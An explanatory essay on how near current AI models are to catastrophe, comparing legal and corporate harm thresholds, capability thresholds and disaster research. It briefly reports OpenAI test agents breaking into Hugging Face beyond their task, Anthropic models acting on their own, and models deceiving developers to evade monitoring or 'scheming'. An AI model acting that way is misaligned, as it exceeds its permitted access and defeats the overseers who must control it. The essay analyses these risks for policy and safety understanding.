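# Are Current Language Models Near Catastrophe? Telling Large AI Harms from World-Scale Ones

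## What is being asked, and what counts as a current system?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will do harm far beyond the scale of ordinary crimes and accidents, up to and including human extinction. People have argued about it for decades, mostly with imagined future machines in mind, but in 2026 the argument turned to systems already on sale. That September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI programs could become capable of taking over the entire internet, with perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Security specialists quickly objected, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

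That exchange mixes up two questions. The first is whether hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a catastrophe or a very large loss that people would eventually recover from. The second is how far today's AI systems are from causing that much damage.

A harm can be enormous and still bounded, meaning that it stops, people can repair it, and society can still respond. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*), but engineers then fixed the machines. A catastrophe is harm above some line of size, spread or irreversibility, so the word is unclear unless the speaker specifies that line. Laws, companies and researchers have set it anywhere from about 50 deaths to the end of humanity. The most extreme kind is existential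 catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Doom" is also imprecise. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

The distance from present systems to any of these lines depends a good deal on what one counts as a present system.

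### From language model to agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit an enormous collection of human writing. They then train it further on instructions, conversations and problems with checkable answers, so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful reply. To produce that reply, software picks one of the likely next pieces, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis measured one current Google model at about 110 pieces a second.

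On its own, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects the text to tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next command based on that result. This loop can go on for a long time. On Artificial Analysis' tests, the average task took Gemini 4 Neon at its highest setting about 21 minutes and cost about $6.44. A swarm is many agents running at once and passing messages to one another. The swarm that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, had about 700 agents, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

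### Which models are current

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose this status within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index of model ability on October 27, 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 58 points. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and came third. Neon was the laboratory's fourth model release in seven weeks.

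OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were ahead of Neon. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects. These three are the leading public models as of early December 2026. A handful of others matter to the argument because of their price or how people can access them.

| Model | Developer | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
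| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's customers |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI's customers, for everyday work |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | All of Anthropic's users |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Organizations that Anthropic approves |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Anthropic's customers |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Google's customers |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Anyone who downloads it |
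| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Anyone who downloads it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Moonshot had promised the weights but not released them by late October |

Most people use public models hosted on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor the text they send and receive over the internet, block a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Sabin that hosted models give defenders a chokepoint that open ones remove, though attackers using open models must pay for the computing. Some attackers are evidently willing to pay. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described malicious users who switched to open models after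 running into Claude's safeguards.

Open models are weaker, but the size of the gap depends on the benchmark. In late October the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's revised index, compared with 58 for the leading model. Before the revision, the gap was 3 points. Private test sets and held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. Developers cannot train on these, so the gap may have widened partly because the tests are harder to game.

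Developers also have models that outsiders can't use. They test new models in-house before release, sometimes for months, and build others purely for research. These models can be stronger than anything on sale and may run with fewer protections. OpenAI's agents were in a pre-release hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, and the company had switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous activity. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) lists three Anthropic models that the company said in July had acted on their own, one of which was an internal research test model. Reassuring facts about a released model may therefore be weak evidence about the developer's internal models.

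One model can be released as two systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic lets everyone use it. Organizations with a legitimate use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anyone who asks whether "Claude" could help with a cyberattack therefore has to specify the system, its tools, and how much computing the user is willing to pay for.

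### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary of risk comes from fields much older than AI, and icy front steps can illustrate it. The ice is a hazard, something that could hurt someone. A broken wrist is a harm, the damage itself. Severity is how bad the harm is, so a broken wrist is more severe than a bruise and less severe than a fractured skull. Probability is the chance of the harm over a stated period, such as one winter.

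Risk combines severity and probability, most simply by multiplying them. A 1-in-100 chance of an injury that costs $5,000 is an expected loss of $50, and so is a 1-in-10,000 chance of an injury that costs $500,000, but few people would feel the same about both. Multiplying works tolerably well for losses that insurers can cover and people can absorb, but it leaves out most of what makes an unrecoverable loss frightening. This is one reason the argument about AI catastrophe often stalls. One side focuses on severity and the other on probability, and each thinks the other has missed something obvious.

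The probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on the precautions people take, just as salting an icy path makes a fall less likely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists on this point and rejects the idea of a dice roll with set odds of disaster. Whether someone can turn a model into a weapon depends on the safeguards and how well the developer tested them, and whether people lose control of it depends on how the developer trained it and whether anyone is willing to hold it back. Amodei sells the models, so this view suits his interests, but it is right as far as it goes. An estimate of AI risk means little without a statement of which precautions are assumed and who is expected to take them.

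### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person uses a model to carry out a harmful purpose. Veiga recounts that in 2025 hackers used Anthropic's AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the model improves the attacker's chance of success compared with the other help available, such as search engines, textbooks and skilled friends. A model can answer alarming questions and still provide little uplift.

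A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend, and an agent can act on those aims. This requires no malice from a person or the model. People often say that such an agent has "gone rogue", which suggests a machine with plans of its own, and some researchers object to the phrase. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist, told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the test environments were badly secured. He has a point about both blame and the remedy, but the agents broke into another company as a step toward completing an assigned test, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for or intended that. Misalignment in this sense covers unwanted means as well as unwanted ends. The severe end of this route is loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop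 or reverse.

Some harm could arrive with no attacker and no runaway agent. Suppose that firms, hospitals and ministries each hand more of their work to AI because it is cheaper and usually better. Each decision is sensible, but after some years the staff who knew how to do the work have gone, the same few models run everything, and nobody can take the work back. Amodei's list of risks includes serious economic disruption alongside misuse and loss of control. Axios, like many popular accounts, describes only two broad paths, people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it, and so leaves out slow change across society. The omission is understandable, since there is no single event to test for or film. The 2024 outage gives some idea of the mechanism. It involved no attack, but so many organizations depended on the same few suppliers that one mistake caused widespread disruption.

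The routes can also make one another worse. A society that relies on a few AI systems has more to lose when a criminal misuses one of them.

### What "near" can mean

Someone who says that current models are near catastrophe may mean that the models can cause one now. Tests of current models are direct evidence about that claim. They may instead mean that models will probably be able to cause one soon, in which case the evidence is the pace of improvement and the remaining obstacles. Or they may mean that catastrophe is likely to happen. This is a much bigger claim, because a catastrophe can be possible for decades without happening. Somebody has to want the harm or some agent has to cause it by accident, and then both the safeguards and the defenders have to fail to stop it.

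The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, found that today's systems are incapable of ending human control. An Axios article reports this finding alongside Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The two are compatible because the report assessed what existing systems can do, while Amodei was guessing at how AI will turn out overall, future systems included. Two people who cite them on opposite sides of an argument about how near AI is to ending human control could accept both, and would disagree only if they also differed about what happens between now and that outcome.

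Amodei's warning about the internet shows how easily a claim's meaning can change when it is retold. He wrote about what a swarm "could be capable of" in six to twelve months (roughly March to September 2027), assuming it had greater abilities than the July swarm but a similar degree of misalignment. In Ortutay's retelling, this conditional claim about ability became a possibility that "could be only six to 12 months away", which sounds more like a forecast of the event.

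Some of the replies are compatible with it. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could do "many billions in damage today". His claim is about present ability, but it concerns a far smaller harm, so it is consistent with the view that no one will take over the whole internet next year. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University complained to ABC News that existential risk gets media hype out of proportion to "its likelihood of happening". He was talking about probability, and a person could agree with him and still expect dangerous abilities within a year. Other analysts in the same article called disaster likely if the industry fails to impose adequate safeguards. Someone who expects those safeguards to come could accept that and still think disaster unlikely.

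This does not resolve every disagreement. Numa Dhamani, who heads machine learning at the security company iVerify, thinks that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible even for AI agents, because the internet is made up of many separate networks and technologies. She and Amodei disagree about the same ability. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, and his essay gives few specifics.

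## How many deaths or dollars make a catastrophe?

Dhamani's question about what "take over" would mean also applies to "catastrophe". Legislators, companies and researchers have mostly answered it with severity thresholds, which are minimum levels of harm, such as a number of deaths or dollars lost. These thresholds vary widely. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack stops several thousand companies from working for a week, costs $12 billion and kills nobody. That cost is twelve times the dollar threshold in California's law but about a thousandth of the one in the best-known scholarly definition.

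### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. "Catastrophic risk" there means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

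- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate clause excludes falls in share value, which matters because share prices swing widely. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement.

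Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough to meet California's threshold, though people often shorten it to "50 deaths". This is low by the standards of ordinary disasters, since around 100 people die on American roads every day. But the harm must come from a "single incident", which makes the threshold harder to meet. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the loss would be $2 billion, but a court might well count this as a million incidents. Slow harm from society's growing dependence on AI would hardly ever qualify.

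Whether the $12 billion attack meets the definition depends not only on its size but also on who was directing the model and how much computation was used to train it. If a criminal gang steered the model at every step, the attack matches none of the listed kinds, because the clause on weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and the clause on cyberattacks requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. If the gang picked the targets and then left the agents alone for days, lawyers could dispute whether the attack qualified. If the agents had broken out of a developer's own test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the attack would easily fit. The model must also have taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is the statute's test for a frontier model. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in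 the future and might need another law.

The form of the losses also matters. Suppose $700 million of the $12 billion was ruined machines, destroyed data and stolen funds, and the remaining $11.3 billion was lost sales and wages for idle staff. Only the $700 million is plainly damage to property or loss of it, and it falls short of the threshold. The statute covers intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that lost contracts or goodwill count too, but the text does not settle the point. If the $11.3 billion were the property losses instead, the attack would be far over the threshold.

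A lopsided split like this is realistic. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and affected 8.5 million Windows machines. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. Engineers could repair the machines, so the loss was mainly in what people could not do in the meantime.

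California's legislators changed both parts of the definition during drafting. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". In a later Assembly analysis, the number of people is 50 and the money clause has its final wording. The legislators thus lowered the threshold for people but arguably narrowed the kinds of financial damage that count. Some of the $11.3 billion, such as payments already owed under contracts, would have been more likely to count under "rights in money".

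New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's definition almost word for word, including the same kinds of incident, exclusions and clause on share value.

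The 50-person, billion-dollar threshold has since reached Congress in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the draft's definition largely in line with those of California, New York and a bill in Illinois. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold. That bill went to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

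Obernolte's bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and requires the model's help to be "not publicly available", where California's law requires it to be "expert-level". If a gang carried out the $12 billion attack by directing the model at every step, the attack could therefore meet the federal definition even though it falls outside California's. However, the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and it still counts only property toward the billion dollars.

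An older federal proposal is based on kinds of harm. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists them as loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming by AI systems, and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. Erosion of civil liberties and competition is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

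### Lines without a number

European law works more like that older proposal. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets no monetary threshold for harm. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Systemic risk" is a danger specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale.

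The $12 billion attack would almost certainly be a serious incident, since $700 million in ruined property is serious in the ordinary sense of the word. If the attack reached European companies, it would also be hard to deny that the danger behind it was systemic. Both points apply whether a gang or a runaway agent was responsible.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defines terms for AI harms of increasing severity in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The least severe is an AI incident, in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, such as an injury or damage to property. A serious incident involves a death or harm of similar gravity, in wording close to the EU's. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The $12 billion attack is a serious incident under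 these definitions for the same reason that it is one in the EU. Whether it is also a disaster depends on who bore the loss. The United States could absorb a loss of that size spread across the country, but a small country could struggle to recover from it without help.

### The companies' own lines

OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws such as California's, has a threshold of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in "property damages or losses" from a single incident. This paraphrase of the legal definition omits serious injuries, though OpenAI gives the figures only as an example of severe harm. OpenAI adds that its internal policy may define catastrophic risk differently.

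OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for its own decisions, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

OpenAI's "economic damage" is much broader than California's "damage to, or loss of, property". All $12 billion would count, including lost sales, but that is only 6% of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can reasonably mean. Because of the difference in wording, an attack that cost $250 billion, nearly all of it in lost business, would be severe harm under OpenAI's policy but could in principle fall short of California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage or loss. Amodei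 thinks a swarm could do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to the internet, which is about OpenAI's threshold.

Anthropic declines to put a number on catastrophic risk. A footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the term refers generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that the company handles statutory definitions in separate documents. The policy's one concrete yardstick is for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, where Anthropic is concerned with events whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The threshold for already known kinds of weapon mentions "catastrophic damages" without such a comparison. An attack costing $12 billion, about a ten-thousandth of the world's yearly output, would not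 destabilize global systems on any natural reading.

Google DeepMind has no number either. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm and attaches different precautions to each, but the glossary defines neither word. A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, complained about this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in whether they say "significant" or "severe", so a reader cannot tell where one level ends and the other begins.

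Google DeepMind's stated reason, in a 2025 paper by its researchers that Barrett and colleagues quote, is that judging whether a harm is severe is "the purview of society" and not for the company to decide. This position has some merit, since few people would want a private company to decide for everyone else how many deaths count as serious. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the company's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They replied that, until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers, because nobody can check a safety claim without knowing what it is meant to rule out. For their own review, they used losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, again from a single incident.

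The reviewers have the stronger argument. A company can publish a working number without imposing it on anyone, and Google DeepMind already relies on the undefined word when it decides what it can release. Part of society, California's legislature, has also now answered the question. Anthropic and OpenAI could at least point to their separate compliance documents, but the GovAI reviewer found no sign that Google DeepMind had written one.

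### From a million deaths to extinction

Researchers who study the largest risks set the threshold far higher. One survey of experts used a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a looser definition. They considered 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, as in a major earthquake. They deliberately left the range between the two undefined. The $12 billion attack falls just above the bottom of that range.

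The Forecasting Research Institute used an even higher threshold in its 2022 tournament, defining a "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which would now be more than 800 million people. It defined extinction to include any fall in the world's population below 5,000. Neither definition includes a dollar figure.

The table lists the definitions by the number of people harmed. If a definition gives no number, its position is partly a guess based on its wording.

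| Definition | People | Money | Does the $12 billion attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Any injury | Any harm to property | Yes |
| EU "serious incident"; OECD "serious AI incident" | One death, or serious harm to health | Serious harm to property | Almost certainly |
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; Great American AI Act draft | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Only if over $1 billion is property and the model acted without oversight or evaded control |
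| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same | Same | Only if over $1 billion is property, but helping people build a "cyber weapon" also qualifies |
| OpenAI, for legal compliance | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in "property damages or losses" | Probably |
| Barrett and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Losses above $1 billion | Yes |
| EU "systemic risk" | No number | No number | Probably, if it reached Europe |
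| OECD "AI disaster" | No number | No number | Only if it strained a society's ability to cope |
| Google DeepMind, "severe harm" | No number | No number | Outsiders cannot tell |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | No |
| Line from a survey of experts | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | No |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No general number; COVID-19 for new weapons | No number | Almost certainly not |
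| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | No, though it is at the bottom of their vague range |
| A tenth of humanity | Over 800 million deaths | None | No |
| Extinction | Everyone, or nearly | None | No |

Ranking the thresholds by dollars instead of deaths would change their order, because OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is hundreds of times lower than the survey's threshold for catastrophe in deaths but higher in dollars. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe harm for OpenAI but fall far below the survey's threshold. One that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet only the survey's threshold.

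This happens because each pair of numbers implies an exchange rate between people and money. In California's law, the rate is $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. It is about $100 million per person in OpenAI's definition, $100,000 in the survey's and $1 million in Bostrom and Ćirković's. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million. Probably nobody chose the rates in these definitions on purpose, but they matter for AI because a cyberattack mostly causes financial losses and a pandemic mostly causes deaths, so the choice of definition can determine which looks closer to catastrophe.

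### Why the lines are so far apart

The thresholds differ largely because they serve different purposes. A legislature sets one to decide who must do what. In California, a large developer has to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, assess those risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York requires reports within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, which is little for companies with revenues above $500 million. Since most of the duties are paperwork, legislators can reasonably set a low threshold.

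The threshold for reporting is lower still. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control. These lower thresholds let regulators learn from incidents with 50 or fewer casualties.

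A company uses its threshold to decide when to add safeguards, which are expensive and can delay a release or block legitimate customers, including biologists. If OpenAI treated every ability that might contribute to 51 injuries as a top-level danger, it would probably have to include a lot of ordinary chemistry and software engineering, and it would pay less attention to the worst risks. That is a fair reason to set a high threshold. But a high threshold also costs companies less to meet, and a vague one costs even less, so their choices deserve more suspicion than those of people with nothing to sell.

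Researchers need a category whose members have enough in common to study together. A survey also needs a threshold that forecasters can't dispute afterwards. A round number of deaths, such as one million, works well for that, even though reaching it doesn't change the nature of a disaster.

Inflation will gradually lower the $1 billion threshold in real terms unless the legislature raises it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to do so for catastrophic risk. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $740 million in 2025 money.

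### Abilities as a stand-in for deaths and dollars

A developer that has just finished training a model can't judge it by a severity threshold, because any deaths or losses are still in the future. Developers therefore use capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a group that tests AI models, describes these as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Under SB 53, the state sets the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe, but large developers choose the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and they must describe those thresholds.

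To convert harms into capabilities it can test for, Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow each path. It builds tests for those capabilities and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the real threshold, to get a warning before a model has the full ability. A model that reaches the real threshold needs, before general release, a written argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

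OpenAI sorts models' cyberattack capabilities into three tiers. A model at the second tier removes bottlenecks for small organizations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021.

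None of these descriptions specifies a number of deaths or dollars, so there is no good way to match the $12 billion attack to a tier. A second-tier model in the hands of a hundred gangs might do more damage than a third-tier model that only a few vetted companies can use. The harm also depends on how many people have access, whether any of them wants to do harm, how quickly the victims can repair their systems, and luck. A capability threshold leaves out most of this, including the probability of harm, so two people can agree that a model has crossed a threshold and still disagree completely about how worried to be.

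Some developers consider the probability of harm as well as its size. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattack refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, and expected harm depends on probability. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm alongside its safeguards before a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organizations would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. These are all judgments that a test score alone can't settle.

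The substitution also favours whatever testers can measure. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can build tests that "closely track the potential for severe harm", according to criteria quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In 2025 it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive", pointing out that an earlier version had considered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks in its compliance document, which also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better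 than testing beforehand.

Capability thresholds still have a great advantage because they can give a warning in time. Companies can also apply them cautiously. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Companies can also tie thresholds to commitments. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts. Anthropic has since changed its policy so that its strictest recommendations are for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow them on its own.

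The harder problem is severe harm that requires no remarkable ability. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe because a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as skilled at covert action as the best humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that the model did not have both. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found them outside AI. The CrowdStrike outage came from one faulty update that passed through ordinary controls. In 2012, a mistake in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the software had access to something important and the usual checks failed, with no stealth involved. A model well below every capability threshold could cause similar harm if someone gave it similar access.

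## What separates a catastrophe from a large mess, besides size?

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 cost several billion dollars but never overwhelmed the people who had to repair it.

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, it sent out the faulty update, and Windows machines began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, and machines that connected after that were safe. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) attributes the crashes to a logic error. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update reached less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

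The best-known loss estimate, $5.4 billion, comes from the insurance firm Parametrix. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers only the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of them lost money directly, $44 million each on average, though airlines lost $143 million each and manufacturers lost little. The British losses mentioned earlier are less certain. Wells (2024), in *CrowdStrike IT outage could cost UK economy up to £2.3bn*, reported an estimate of £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion from the risk-modelling firm Kovrr, based on how many firms use this kind of software, not on their accounts. A worldwide total would be higher than either estimate.

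Most victims had to bear the loss themselves, according to Gorelick (2024). CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, expected insurers to pay out between $400 million and $1.5 billion worldwide. That might have been the largest single loss in cyber insurance history, but in CyberCube's model a loss of this size is expected every two to six years. Its extreme scenarios, expected once in 200 years, reach 234% of a year's premiums, or about $35 billion at 2024 levels.

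The failure also disrupted hospitals, where money is a poor measure of harm. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned American hospitals' systems over the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. The disrupted services included fetal monitoring and access to patients' records. Most came back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days, partly because a technician had to repair each machine by hand. The study did not measure whether any patients were harmed. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

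### When the rescuers are victims too

Disaster researchers debated this kind of distinction long before it was applied to AI. E. L. Quarantelli, who founded the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, thought a catastrophe differs from a disaster in kind, much as a disaster differs from a bad traffic accident. He set out the differences in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, published by the SSRC after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

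A catastrophe damages most of a community, while a disaster leaves most of it intact. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, so people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St. Croix in 1989, so people there had nobody to move in with. A catastrophe also hits the emergency services' own buildings and staff. In some Indonesian towns, the 2004 tsunami killed practically all the medical personnel. Nearby communities can't help because they have been hit too. The small cities of southern Mississippi would normally have looked to New Orleans for help after a hurricane, but Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans.

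In a catastrophe, ordinary life also stops everywhere at once. After the Northridge earthquake hit Los Angeles in 1994, 12,000 people still went to the racetrack that afternoon. Nothing like that was possible in New Orleans after Katrina. Quarantelli adds longer national media coverage and the direct involvement of top politicians, but these are weaker criteria because they depend partly on who is watching and who is in office.

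He thinks individuals behave much the same in catastrophes as in disasters, seldom panicking and usually helping their neighbours. Organizations do worse in catastrophes because they lose the staff, offices and communications they need to coordinate.

By this standard, the CrowdStrike failure was not a catastrophe. Two-thirds of the hospitals in the study had no detectable disruption, the technicians could get to work, and Microsoft worked on repairs with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. The standard needs some adjustment for world-scale harm, though. New Orleans was helpless on its own after Katrina, but the rest of the United States was intact and could send help. If every country were hit as badly as New Orleans was, there would be no outside help.

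### How far it reaches and how it gets there

Besides setting a $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, Nick Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity, in a grid that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces. A harm may affect one person, a locality, most of the world, many generations, or nearly all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential catastrophe is crushing and affects nearly everyone who will ever live.

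The grid accounts for time, which death counts leave out. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill fewer people than an earthquake and still ruin the lives of everyone born afterwards. Grey and Segerie therefore separate catastrophic risks from existential ones by whether humanity could recover. They define a catastrophe as affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population. Because they count everyone affected, and not just the dead, they can include the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, about 3% to 5% of humanity, but infected far more.

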